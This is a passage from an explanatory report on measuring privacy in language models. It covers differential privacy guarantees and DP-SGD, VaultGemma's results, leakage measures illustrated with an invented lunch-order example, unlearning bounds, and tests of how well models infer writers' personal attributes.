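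*Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) calls the membership limit at ε = 8 nearly vacuous and notes that better mathematics won't improve it, because it is already tight. But it adds that ε = 8 can still give some protection, because the definition of differential privacy assumes an attacker who knows everything about the training set except whether it includes a particular record, and real attackers know much less. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) points to a growing body of work that links values of ε to the success rates of known attacks. Those rates help estimate today's risk, but they don't guarantee protection against future attacks.

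The δ term allows for rare failures. A procedure that published a record in full with probability δ, and otherwise revealed nothing, would satisfy the definition, so δ has to be tiny. There is no agreed value, and *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) warns that an organization can advertise a smaller ε by choosing a larger δ. Its main example is the 2020 US census, with ε = 19.61 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Since e^19.61 is about 330 million, that pair alone puts almost no limit on how accurate a membership test can be. The actual protection may be stronger, because one procedure can satisfy many pairs of ε and δ, and the full set of pairs can give a tighter limit.

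### How private training works

In ordinary training, the developer takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, which is the change to the weights that would make that example more probable. The developer then moves the weights in the average direction. An unusual example can have a very large gradient and leave a strong trace. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, prevents this as follows:

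1. Draw each batch at random, giving every example the same small chance of selection.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example.
3. Clip the gradients by shrinking any that is longer than a fixed length C down to C. If C is 1 and the letter about Maria's bees has a gradient of length 8, the letter loses seven-eighths of its influence. A routine reminder with a gradient of length 0.5 loses none.
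4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random noise with standard deviation σ × C to each number in the total.
5. Divide by the batch size and update the weights.
6. Add the privacy cost of the step to a running total, and stop before the total passes the promised ε. Developers usually choose σ in advance so that the planned number of steps fits.

Clipping limits how much any example can contribute, and the noise hides contributions up to that limit. Clipping alone gives no differential privacy guarantee, but it may still affect memorization. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) therefore includes a clipping-only version of each model to isolate the effect of the noise.

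The amount of noise doesn't depend on the batch size, so a larger batch reduces its effect. Google used batches of about 518,000 text sequences, with σ = 0.61, to train VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model that it released in September 2025. The 13 trillion tokens of training data would make about 13 billion sequences, so each sequence had roughly a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in any given batch. Google's announcement, *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), advises developers to train a much smaller model with much larger batches than they would without differential privacy.

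### What counts as one record

A developer who reports ε = 2 also has to state the unit of privacy, which is what the guarantee protects. The experts surveyed in *We Need a Standard* (2025) said that any description of a guarantee should include this unit, along with ε, δ, the mechanism and the effect on usefulness.

VaultGemma's privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google packed short documents together and split long ones, so a memoir of 100,000 tokens would become about 98 separately protected sequences. According to Google's technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), the training mixture could also include a document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record.

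A document-level guarantee would cover the whole memoir, and a user-level guarantee would cover everything its author wrote. Sinha and McKenna say that user-level protection is better when it is clear which data belong to which user, which is rarely true of web text. The experiments in *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) use user-level protection for about 80,000 emails by 148 employees of the energy company Enron, and example-level protection for mathematical web pages.

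The unit of privacy matters because the guarantee weakens when a fact is repeated across records. If a fact appears in k records, removing it means removing all k, and a guarantee of ε for one record becomes kε for the group. At ε = 2, a fact in ten records has a guarantee of only ε = 20, which allows removing the fact to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^20, or about 485 million.

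| Records containing the fact | Guarantee for the fact | Highest TPR at an FPR of 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | ε = 2 | 0.74% |
| 2 | ε = 4 | 5.5% |
| 3 | ε = 6 | 40% |
| 4 | ε = 8 | No useful limit |
| 10 | ε = 20 | No useful limit |

If all three copies of Maria's letter (to her doctor, pharmacy and insurer) reach the training data, the third row applies. The failure allowance also grows, to k × e^((k−1)ε) × δ for k records. With VaultGemma's δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, it is about 7% for ten records. These are worst-case limits, and the actual leakage may be much smaller.

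For the same reason, strongly protecting each email may protect the person who wrote them only weakly. Enron employees wrote an average of about 540 emails each, so ε = 0.1 per email would guarantee only ε = 54 for a typical employee. To protect people, a developer has to clip each person's total contribution.

### What VaultGemma gained and lost

VaultGemma has a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per sequence. Google compared its scores with those of two models trained without differential privacy:

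| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google concludes that models trained with differential privacy are about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Privacy does not account for all of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma uses the older Gemma 2 data and training recipe.

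Google also ran the standard extraction test on about a million samples of training text and detected no exact or approximate memorization. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, object that random samples are mostly text that appears once, which the guarantee protects best. They tested 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, and VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly. Gemma 2 2B, trained on the same data without differential privacy, completed 10.9%. When they sampled five times per passage, VaultGemma completed 9.8%.

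They couldn't confirm that the passages were in VaultGemma's training data, and they didn't test it on matched unseen text, so VaultGemma may have predicted some of the 7.6% without memorizing them. But in one case it completed the second half of a SHA-1 hash, which is effectively random and can't be predicted without having seen it. These results don't contradict Google's guarantee, which allows for memorization of repeated text, but they do mean that Google's finding of "no detectable memorization" applies only to the kind of text it sampled.

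Private training also makes models less accurate about facts. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, asked models to write encyclopedia articles and checked the claims against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although its training predates all of those Wikipedia articles.

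They also fine-tuned the open model GPT-J on new articles about AI. Without differential privacy, 37.7% of its claims were correct, compared with 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. GPT-J had scored 32.9% before fine-tuning, so at ε = 8 there is no sign that it learned anything from the articles. The privately trained models made false claims rather than leaving out what they had failed to learn, possibly because the noise spreads probability across more of the possible next words.

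In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts for 15 passes. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. VaultGemma has a stricter ε but completed passages that may have appeared only five times. However, GPT-2's training set was tiny by comparison, so a given ε required far more noise relative to the data. A passage that appears five times in the Pile may also appear thousands of times in Google's data. A developer therefore can't use either result as a rule for how many repetitions are safe.

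Later work has focused on private fine-tuning, which costs far less than private training from scratch. In a June talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) presented the software behind VaultGemma as a tool for companies that fine-tune models on their own data. The privacy guarantee from fine-tuning covers only the fine-tuning data. Google warns in its technical report that the underlying model may already have memorized personal details, and that calling the result "private" can create a false sense of security.

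### Auditing a claimed guarantee

A programming mistake can void the guarantee without any visible sign. An auditor can look for such mistakes by attacking the training procedure and calculating how large ε must be for the attack to have done so well. With FNR for the share of members that the attack misses, *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) gives the lower bound as the larger of

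ln[(1 − δ − FPR) ÷ FNR] and ln[(1 − δ − FNR) ÷ FPR]

The error rates can come from LiRA or any other membership test. Suppose an attack identifies 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. Ignoring δ, ε must be at least ln(3.8), or about 1.3. This disproves a developer's claim that ε = 1. It is consistent with a claim that ε = 8 but doesn't confirm it, since a stronger attack might push the lower bound above 8. For the same reason, a low audit result for a model trained without differential privacy doesn't guarantee any level of privacy.

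A strict audit lets the attacker choose the rest of the training set and the records to tell apart, because the definition covers the worst case. The number of trials limits what an audit can find. If an attack makes no mistakes on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence, so even this perfect result can't show that ε is above about 5.8.

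### Does private information fit into records?

Brown and colleagues accept the mathematics of differential privacy but doubt that it protects what people mean by privacy. It requires a clearly bounded unit of data to protect, and they argue that secrets in ordinary language have no clear boundaries. Protecting single words or sentences might hide a password but little else. In their example, Bob tells Charlie about Alice's divorce, and neither user-level protection for Alice nor protection for each conversation covers what Bob said.

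Brown and colleagues also reject the idea, implicit in the group guarantee, that information becomes less private as more people share it. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of financial documents, for over a year before publication. The leak stayed secret throughout, but a model trained on the journalists' emails could have learned about it from hundreds of people. They would prefer a "secret-level" guarantee that covers every mention of a secret, but a developer would first have to find all the mentions. Differential privacy appeals to developers partly because it doesn't require that search.

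One reply is that this weakening is deliberate. Dwork and Naor wanted databases to reveal facts about large groups, so they expected the protection to fade as a group grows. This reasoning suits a medical survey, which is meant to find patterns across thousands of patients. It suits the journalists' case less well, because a secret discussed in hundreds of emails is still not a fact about the population.

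Another reply is that imperfect protection is better than none. Brown and colleagues agree that private training protects individuals better than ordinary training, and that actual leakage is often well below the proven limit. Choosing a different unit of protection can also answer part of their objection. A clinic could group its letters by patient number and protect all of Maria's letters together, whoever wrote them. It couldn't include her sister's emails, though, and a developer who trains on web pages has no patient numbers. Brown and colleagues' objection is therefore strongest for general-purpose models, which they conclude should be trained only on text that people meant to make public.

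### What the guarantee leaves open

Differential privacy gives little or no protection to a fact that appears in many records. Sinha and McKenna say that VaultGemma has essentially not learned a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can generally provide one that many sequences support. DP-SGD does not distinguish a widely repeated secret from a widely repeated public fact, so if enough pages mention Maria's diabetes, a model trained with it may state that she has the disease.

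The guarantee also doesn't cover attribute inference. A privately trained model can learn the medical knowledge needed to infer Maria's condition from her posts, just as it can learn the link between smoking and cancer, from the data of thousands of other patients.

Private training also doesn't protect text in the model's context. An assistant built on VaultGemma could copy out a letter pasted into its prompt. Protecting such text takes a separate mechanism with its own guarantee. *ScoreShield* (2026) tests one for systems that search a collection of documents and add the best matches to the context. The mechanism applies differential privacy to the similarity scores that rank the documents. Gemma 3 12B answered 55.5% of questions correctly with ordinary search, but only 39.4% with private scores at ε = 1 and 40.4% at ε = 10, both below the baseline of about 46%. Accuracy recovered to between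 52% and 55% at ε = 100, but that ε is far too high to limit what an attacker could learn.

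## Measuring how much an output tells an observer

Quantitative information flow measures how much an output tells an observer, such as what Maria Lind's caterer learns from a lunch order. It does this by comparing the observer's beliefs about a secret before and after the output. Differential privacy does not measure this, but limits how much one training record can change a model.

### The prior, the channel and the posterior

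Suppose the secret is whether a customer has no relevant condition, hypertension or diabetes. Before seeing an order, the caterer gives these probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, which are the prior. The assistant knows the customer's condition and orders a plain, low-salt or low-sugar meal. The channel is the table of probabilities for each order given each condition (all the numbers are invented):

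| Condition | Prior | Plain | Low-salt | Low-sugar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Hypertension | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Diabetes | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 |

Once the order arrives, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior:

P(condition | order) = prior × channel entry ÷ P(order)

For a low-sugar order, multiplying each prior by its channel entry gives 0.045, 0.0035 and 0.0195. These add up to 0.068, so the probability of diabetes is 0.0195 / 0.068, or about 29%.

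| Order | Share of orders | None | Hypertension | Diabetes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 84.0% | 96.4% | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Low-salt | 9.2% | 48.9% | 49.5% | 1.6% |
| Low-sugar | 6.8% | 66.2% | 5.1% | 28.7% |

### Five measures of the same lunch

Researchers have several ways to condense these tables into one number, and they disagree about this lunch.

| Measure | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
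| Mutual information | How much uncertainty does the order remove on average? | 0.17 bits |
| Bayes vulnerability | How often is a single best guess right? | 0.9000 before, 0.9005 after |
| Min-entropy leakage | By what factor does that chance grow? | 1.0006, or 0.0008 bits |
| g-leakage | How much more can an observer with a particular aim gain? | Depends on the aim |
| Capacity | How large can the average leakage get for any prior? | A factor of 2.2, or 1.14 bits |

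Mutual information comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

The entropy of the prior is 0.56 bits. After the order, the average entropy of the posterior is 0.39 bits. The mutual information is the difference, about 0.17 bits.

Bayes vulnerability is the chance of being right for an observer who gets one guess. Before the order, the best guess is "no condition", which is right 90% of the time. After it, the observer picks the most likely condition for each order. With π for the prior and C for the channel, Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2016), in *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow*, write the two quantities as

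V(π) = max over x of π(x)

V(π, C) = Σ over y of [max over x of π(x) × C(x, y)]

The second sum is 0.81 + 0.0455 + 0.045 = 0.9005. It hardly changes because the best guess changes only for low-salt orders, where hypertension is barely more likely than no condition. After a low-sugar order, "no condition" is still the best guess. Min-entropy leakage is the base-2 logarithm of V(π, C) ÷ V(π).

Most observers aren't trying to win a guessing game, though. The g-leakage framework replaces the single guess with a gain function g(w, x), which gives the observer's payoff for taking action w when the secret is x:

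V_g(π, C) = Σ over y of [max over w of Σ over x of π(x) × C(x, y) × g(w, x)]

Kawamoto and colleagues list gain functions for an observer who must name the exact secret, one who only has to name a group containing it, and one who gets several tries. With two tries, the chance of naming the customer's condition rises from 97% to 98.6%.

A gain function can also represent money. Suppose a company that sells glucose monitors has $10 to spend on each customer. It can keep the $10 or spend it on a free sample, which brings in $100 if the customer has diabetes and nothing otherwise. If the company can't see customers' lunch orders, a sample would bring in $3 on average, so it keeps the money. If it can see the orders, it sends samples only to customers who ordered a low-sugar lunch, where a sample brings in about $29 on average. This raises its average from $10 to $11.27 per customer. The orders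 are therefore worth $1.27 per customer to the company, although they barely help someone who only wants to guess correctly whether a customer has diabetes.

Capacity is the largest min-entropy leakage for any prior. To compute it, add up the largest entry in each column of the channel and take the logarithm:

capacity = log₂(0.90 + 0.65 + 0.65) = log₂ 2.2 = 1.14 bits

The meal channel reaches this value when the three conditions are equally likely. Seeing the output then raises an observer's chance of guessing correctly from one third to 73%. Capacity also limits g-leakage, by a result known as the "miracle" theorem. If gains are never negative, no observer can multiply their expected gain by more than 2.2, whatever their prior beliefs or goals.

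The limit can be reached even with the original prior. A bookmaker offering fair odds would pay $1.11 on a $1 bet on "no condition", $14.29 on hypertension and $33.33 on diabetes. Any $1 bet made without seeing the order returns $1 on average. Someone who sees the order first and bets on the condition it fits best gets back $2.20 on average.

### Averages and worst cases

The low-sugar order multiplies the probability of diabetes by 9.6, but the chance of a correct guess rises by only 0.05 percentage points because Bayes vulnerability averages over all orders, and 84% of them are plain.

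Mutual information is an average, so it can make a serious leak look small. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) repeats an example from the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith, who raised this objection. Suppose a system reveals a whole 128-bit encryption key one time in eight and nothing otherwise. An attacker now gets the key one time in eight, when before they had no realistic chance of guessing it. Yet the mutual information is only 16 bits, which makes the system look fairly safe because seven-eighths of the uncertainty remains. Min-entropy leakage is large for this leak, at about 125 bits, though it can be small for others.

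Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, propose scoring each output separately, by the largest factor by which it raises the probability of any secret:

leakage of output y = log of [max over x of P(x | y) ÷ P(x)]

The factors for the three lunches are 1.07 (plain), 7.1 (low-salt) and 9.6 (low-sugar). The paper motivates the measure with two channels, each with a capacity of one bit. Both double the average chance of guessing one of three equally likely secrets, from a third to two-thirds. In the first channel, the observer is never more than two-thirds sure of the secret. In the second, one output reveals the secret completely, and it occurs a sixth of the time. The paper suggests that an average may not be good enough in fields such as healthcare.

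The right figure depends on who bears the harm. An average is reasonable for estimating what a company could earn from thousands of orders. But Maria, who has diabetes, gets the low-sugar lunch 65% of the time, and the average is a poor measure of her own exposure. A developer should therefore report the worst output and how often it occurs alongside any average.

The channel is also differentially private. The largest ratio between two entries in the same column is 0.65 / 0.05 = 13, so changing the customer's condition can change the probability of an order by a factor of at most 13, which gives ε = ln 13, or about 2.6. This is local differential privacy, which compares two possible conditions of one person instead of two training sets. *Beyond Epsilon* (Gonze, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) describes e^ε as the channel's worst-case capacity. No order can raise the probability of a condition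 by a factor of more than 13, and the actual factor gets close to 13 only when the condition is very rare.

They also warn that ε limits only the worst case, so two systems with the same ε can leak very different amounts. Suppose the assistant replaces 99 out of 100 special meals with plain ones. The ratio is still 13 and ε is unchanged, but capacity falls from 1.14 bits to 0.02. On average, no observer can learn more from the new channel than from the old one, because anyone who sees the old orders could make the same replacements. But on the rare day when a low-sugar lunch order arrives, the caterer's estimate still rises to 29%.

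*Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) proves that a small ε forces both mutual information and min-entropy leakage to be small, but that both can approach zero while ε grows without limit. If the assistant wrote "insulin" on one in a million orders from diabetic customers and never on other customers' orders, both averages would hardly change, but the assistant would not satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε.

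### Why language models are hard to fit into a table

The meal channel has nine entries, but a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 10²²⁵ possible 50-token replies, and each would need its own column. A tester could group the replies, for example by which meal they order, but the measurement would then miss any information in their wording or length.

The rows are easier to fill in when the secret is in the context than when it is in the weights. For a secret in the context, the tester can change "diabetes" to "hypertension" in the assistant's memory and run the same request again, whereas a secret in the weights requires a model trained on different data for each row.

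Testers rarely know the observer's prior. A colleague who thinks there is a 50% chance that Maria has diabetes would raise that to 93% after seeing a low-sugar order, while the caterer would only reach 29%. Capacity removes the need to choose a prior, but it can greatly overstate the leakage. For the caterer's prior, min-entropy leakage is less than a thousandth of capacity.

**Repeated queries.** Observers often see more than one output. Kawamoto and colleagues model repeated runs on the same secret by multiplying the channel's probabilities. Each low-sugar order multiplies the odds of diabetes by 13, so two of them raise the probability to 84% and three raise it to over 98%. Averaged over all possible orders, the chance of a correct guess rises to 93.8% with two orders, and min-entropy leakage is about 74 times as large as with one. Doubling the leakage measured for one order would therefore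 badly underestimate the leakage from two.

The multiplication is valid only if the orders are independent given the condition. If some healthy customers like low-sugar food and order it every day, the caterer learns much less from the second order. With greedy decoding, an assistant that gets the same request would place the same order again, and the caterer would learn nothing new from the second order.

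*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) applies this reasoning to attacks on seven language models and finds that the number of queries an attacker needs is roughly inversely proportional to the bits each answer leaks. Very weak traces can together reveal a secret. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) asked a model holding a secret four-digit PIN for random numbers. Three answers were never enough to identify the PIN, but about 20 were enough in roughly half of cases.

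A conversation further complicates measurement because the observer chooses each question after seeing the last answer. Mestel proves that in simple deterministic systems with a fixed number of internal states, total leakage over a long interaction grows either linearly or only logarithmically with the interaction's length, and a fast algorithm can determine which. Language models are random and vastly larger, so nobody can run that algorithm on them.

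**Correlated secrets.** An output about one person can reveal something about another. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) models this by multiplying a table that links the second secret to the first by the channel's own table. Suppose Maria's twin has diabetes in half of the cases where Maria does and in 2% of the others. Maria's low-sugar order raises the probability that the twin has diabetes from about 3% to 16%, although the twin has never used the assistant. Mestel shows that capacity also limits this kind of leakage. Dalenius's goal of revealing nothing new about anyone is unattainable, but a tester who knows the capacity can bound the average gain for any related secret.

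When records in a dataset are correlated, an output can reveal a person's sensitive attribute even under strict differential privacy. Saeidian, Oechtering and Skoglund (2025), in *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, give an example in which Bob's sensitive attribute is a number j, and the database he belongs to contains j × 10,000 cancer patients. The database publishes the number of patients with enough noise for ε = 0.1, a very strict guarantee. The noise is typically around ten patients, so anyone who knows how the count depends on j can divide the published number by 10,000 and round to get Bob's attribute.

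Removing Bob's record would have changed the count by at most one, so his participation revealed almost nothing, and the guarantee covers only what his participation reveals. But the leak is large when measured against what the attacker believed beforehand. The two baselines agree when records are independent, but Saeidian and colleagues prove that when records are correlated, a differentially private release can leak almost as much about one entry as publishing that entry would. Bob's database is contrived, but emails among friends and letters about one patient are also correlated, though less extremely.

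### Estimating leakage with a trained guesser

Since nobody can write out the channel of a language model, a tester has to estimate leakage from samples. Counting how often each output follows each secret works for three kinds of lunch, but it fails for free text, where most outputs occur only once. Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2019), in *F-BLEAU*, replaced counting with a classifier that learns to guess the secret from the output. Romanelli and Palamidessi (2020), in *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning*, extended the method to any gain function. For a secret in the context, it works like this:

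1. Draw secrets at random from the prior, put each one in the context, and record the model's output.
2. Train a guesser on some of these pairs to choose the action with the highest expected gain.
3. Measure its average gain on pairs it hasn't seen.
4. Subtract a margin for sampling error, and compare the result with the gain from the best blind guess.

The result is a lower bound on vulnerability because no guesser can beat the best possible one. If a trained guesser gets 40% of fresh samples right, the best possible guesser would get at least 40% right, apart from sampling error, and might do better. If the trained guesser does no better than a blind guess, the output may be safe or the guesser may be bad. Schröer, Randone and colleagues (2024) note in *Symbolic Quantitative Information Flow for Probabilistic Programs* that underestimating leakage can mean missing a real weakness, so a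 tester shouldn't present a low score as proof of safety.

Whether a guesser needs fewer examples than counting depends on the system. In one of Cherubin and colleagues' simulations, with 100 secrets and 10,000 possible outputs, counting needed 35,016 examples for an accurate estimate. A guesser that looked up the most similar earlier output needed only 333, because similar outputs tended to come from the same secret. In another simulation, the two methods needed almost the same number, and in a third, designed to mislead the guesser, it needed more than counting did. No method can guarantee accuracy on a limited sample for every possible system, so Cherubin and colleagues recommend trying several.

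The choice of gain function affects how many orders the test needs. A tester would need about 1.4 million lunch orders to show, with an effect twice its standard error, that they raise the chance of a correct guess by 0.0005. Showing that they help the company selling glucose monitors would take about 400.

A trained guesser can also provide a lower bound on mutual information. If it gives a probability for every possible secret, then

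mutual information ≥ H(secret) − average of −log₂(probability given to the true secret)

Fairoze and colleagues used the same average to report how much uncertainty remained about random two-digit secrets held by assistants. This uncertainty would be 6.64 bits if nothing leaked, and it fell to 0.54 bits for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

It helps that the testers drew the secrets themselves. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that if a tester knows nothing about the distributions, no reliable lower bound computed from N samples can be much larger than ln N. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) points out that the number of samples needed therefore grows exponentially with the information to be certified, so certifying a 30-bit leak would take about a billion samples. But a tester who draws secrets uniformly from a known list knows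 H(secret) exactly and has to estimate only the guesser's average, which takes far fewer samples.

### Upper limits on a leak you can recognize

People who study unlearning, the removal of chosen information from a trained model, usually want the opposite kind of bound. They want to be able to claim that the model gives away the removed information at most some percentage of the time. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, compute such limits by sampling n answers to a question and counting the ones that leak. The upper limit is the highest leak rate at which so few leaks would still have a probability of at least α. When no answer leaks, this is

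upper limit = 1 − α^(1/n)

With 95% confidence (α = 0.05), 100 clean answers put the leak rate below 3%, and 1,024 clean answers put it below 0.3%. If each answer instead gets a score between 0 and 1, such as its overlap with the removed text, the tester can take the share of answers above a threshold and add a margin:

margin = √(ln(1/α) ÷ 2n)

For 1,024 answers that is 3.8 percentage points, a much looser limit, but it holds for all thresholds at once.

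They tested a version of Llama 2 that Microsoft researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. With greedy decoding, the model seemed to have forgotten the answers, but sampling produced correct ones. For 38% of the questions, the upper limit on leakage was above 10%. That 38% depends partly on how many answers they sampled, because the limit can exceed 10% even when none of the sampled answers leak anything (20 clean answers would give a limit of 14%). The correct answers themselves are better evidence that the unlearning had failed.

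*Leak@k* (2025) scores the worst of k sampled answers instead, which suits a user who can press "regenerate".

These limits apply to one prompt, one decoding procedure and one kind of leak that the tester can recognize, such as a keyword. A tester who searched Maria's lunch orders for the word "diabetes" could collect thousands without it and certify a leak rate close to zero, even though the caterer's estimate still rose from 3% to 29%. A trained guesser could find that leak, but can't certify that no others exist. A developer making a safety claim needs both tests, but even together they don't put an upper limit on what an unknown observer could infer.

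### Bits stored in the weights

Researchers also use bits to measure how much a model has memorized, and it is easy to confuse this with how much its outputs reveal. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, define memorization through compression. The more probable a model makes a text, the fewer bits it takes to encode the text with that model's help. They compare the model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the language:

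bits memorized = log₂ P(text | model) − log₂ P(text | reference)

If encoding Maria's letter takes 300 bits with the reference model and 260 with the clinic's model, the clinic's model has memorized 40 bits of it. This measure leaves out what both models can predict, and it is zero if the reference model needs fewer bits.

To find the most a model can memorize, they trained small GPT-style models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random tokens. Nothing in random data generalizes, so everything the model learns is memorization. As they added data, the total amount memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

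Estimates of how much information a model stores per parameter depend on the experiment. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes earlier estimates as 2 to 4 bits per parameter. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) notes that the 2-bit estimate came from models that saw each fact 1,000 times, and that 100 exposures gave only 1 bit. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per parameter from a similar test with random labels.

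If 3.6 bits per parameter also holds for much larger models, a model with 8 billion parameters can memorize about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which works out to about 0.002 bits per token. The model could have memorized only a tiny part of its training data, but some popular books take up far more bits per token than the average.

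Knowing the model's total capacity doesn't help Maria either. An observer who starts from the prior of 3% needs log₂(1/0.03), or about 5 bits, to learn for certain that she has diabetes, which is less than two parameters can hold at that rate. The count of 40 bits memorized from her letter would be the same whether most of them concerned its date and reference number or they included her diagnosis.

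Stored bits may also never reach an observer through ordinary prompting. In some of Morris and colleagues' models, a simple membership test scored 0.97 (guessing scores 0.5), but the standard extraction test recovered nothing.

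## Measuring what a model can infer about a writer

A language model can infer Maria Lind's diagnosis from her public posts even if it never trained on her clinic's letter. Attribute inference tests measure how often a model correctly infers a writer's unstated traits from their text.

### The task

The tester starts with pairs (u, t), where t is text that person u wrote, and a list of attributes such as age, location and occupation. For each attribute a, the tester has a label uᵃ, the value they take to be true. They put t into a fixed prompt that asks for three guesses, g₁ to g₃, with the likeliest first, and compute

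top-k accuracy = share of labels for which uᵃ is among g₁ … gₖ

The prompt has to be the same for everyone, or it could carry extra information about the person. The tester also needs a rule for scoring near misses. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), the first large study of this kind, accepted a guessed age within five years of the true one. If someone lived in Cleveland and the model answered "Ohio", the study counted the answer separately as less precise.

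### The first large test

Staab and colleagues collected 5,814 comments that 520 Reddit users wrote between 2012 and early 2016, and labeled eight attributes of the users by hand. They give the example of a commuter who complains about getting stuck waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 deduced that the writer lived in Melbourne, which is known for that maneuver.

The labelers could see which forum each comment came from and could use a search engine for the hardest cases, while the models saw only the comments and their dates. GPT-4's first guess matched 85.5% of the 1,066 labels that the labelers were reasonably sure of, and one of its three guesses matched 95.2%. The accuracy of its first guesses ranged from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex. The top-3 figure is less impressive than it looks because about a quarter of the labels were for sex, which had only two options, so a list of three guesses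 would almost always include the right one.

Human labeling took 112 hours, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour, or $4.30 per writer. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20, or 4 cents per writer. The time comparison somewhat favors the model, because the script ran eight requests in parallel and the labelers also had to rate the difficulty and certainty of every label.

### Where the labels come from

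The labels in this test are what the labelers deduced, so 85.5% is how often GPT-4 agreed with them. If the labelers and the model both assume that someone who writes about engines is a man, their shared mistake counts as a success. The labels are at least fairly consistent, since 222 of 246 matched when the researchers labeled about a quarter of the data a second time. But the test can't show whether GPT-4 is better than a person, because it scores GPT-4 against human answers.

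*SPARC* (2026) describes two other datasets. RedDust labels over 300,000 Reddit users from statements they made about themselves. SynthPAI contains comments that language models wrote in the character of invented people. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) used SynthPAI and a set of real Reddit users who displayed their age or sex in a tag beside their name.

| Data | Source of the labels | Main weakness | Best top-1 result |
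| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staab and colleagues' Reddit users | Labelers' deductions | Model and labelers can share a mistake | 85.5% (GPT-4) |
| SynthPAI | Profiles given to the models that wrote the comments | Invented writers may drop unnaturally clear hints | 88.7% (GPT-4o) |
| Reddit users with tags | The users themselves | People who display their age may also reveal more in their posts | 92.1% (GPT-4o, age and sex only) |

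GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models would probably do better. The scores also depend heavily on the scoring rules. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports 70.6% for GPT-4o on SynthPAI, 18 points lower than Khan and colleagues' score. Khan and colleagues used a filtered subset and accepted the right region when the model missed the town, which may explain much of the gap.

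Khan and colleagues also traced each deduction to particular posts. For the tagged Reddit users, the posts their system cited made up a median of about 3% of a person's history. From those posts alone, GPT-4o got 51.9% of the attributes right, compared with 7.5% from the same number of random posts. Maria might therefore be able to protect her diagnosis fairly well by editing a few posts.

### Subtracting guesses and memorized facts

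A model can guess correctly about someone without using anything they wrote. Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 a few census facts about New Yorkers, such as their area, job and citizenship, and asked it to guess others, such as income. It did better than always guessing the most common value. A test of what a model infers from writing should therefore subtract what a guesser could achieve without the text. The advantage formula, (P − G) / (1 − G), does this, where P is the model's accuracy with the text and G is the guesser's accuracy without it. If half of the labeled users fell into one income bracket, GPT-4's 62.5% accuracy on income would be an advantage of only 0.25.

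Staab and colleagues don't report this correction for their Reddit users. They also tested GPT-4 on a separate collection of tweets with equal numbers of men and women, where blind guessing gets 50%. GPT-4 identified the author's gender correctly 90.2% of the time, an advantage of about 0.8. This is better evidence of inference than its 97.8% accuracy on Reddit, where the share of men is unknown.

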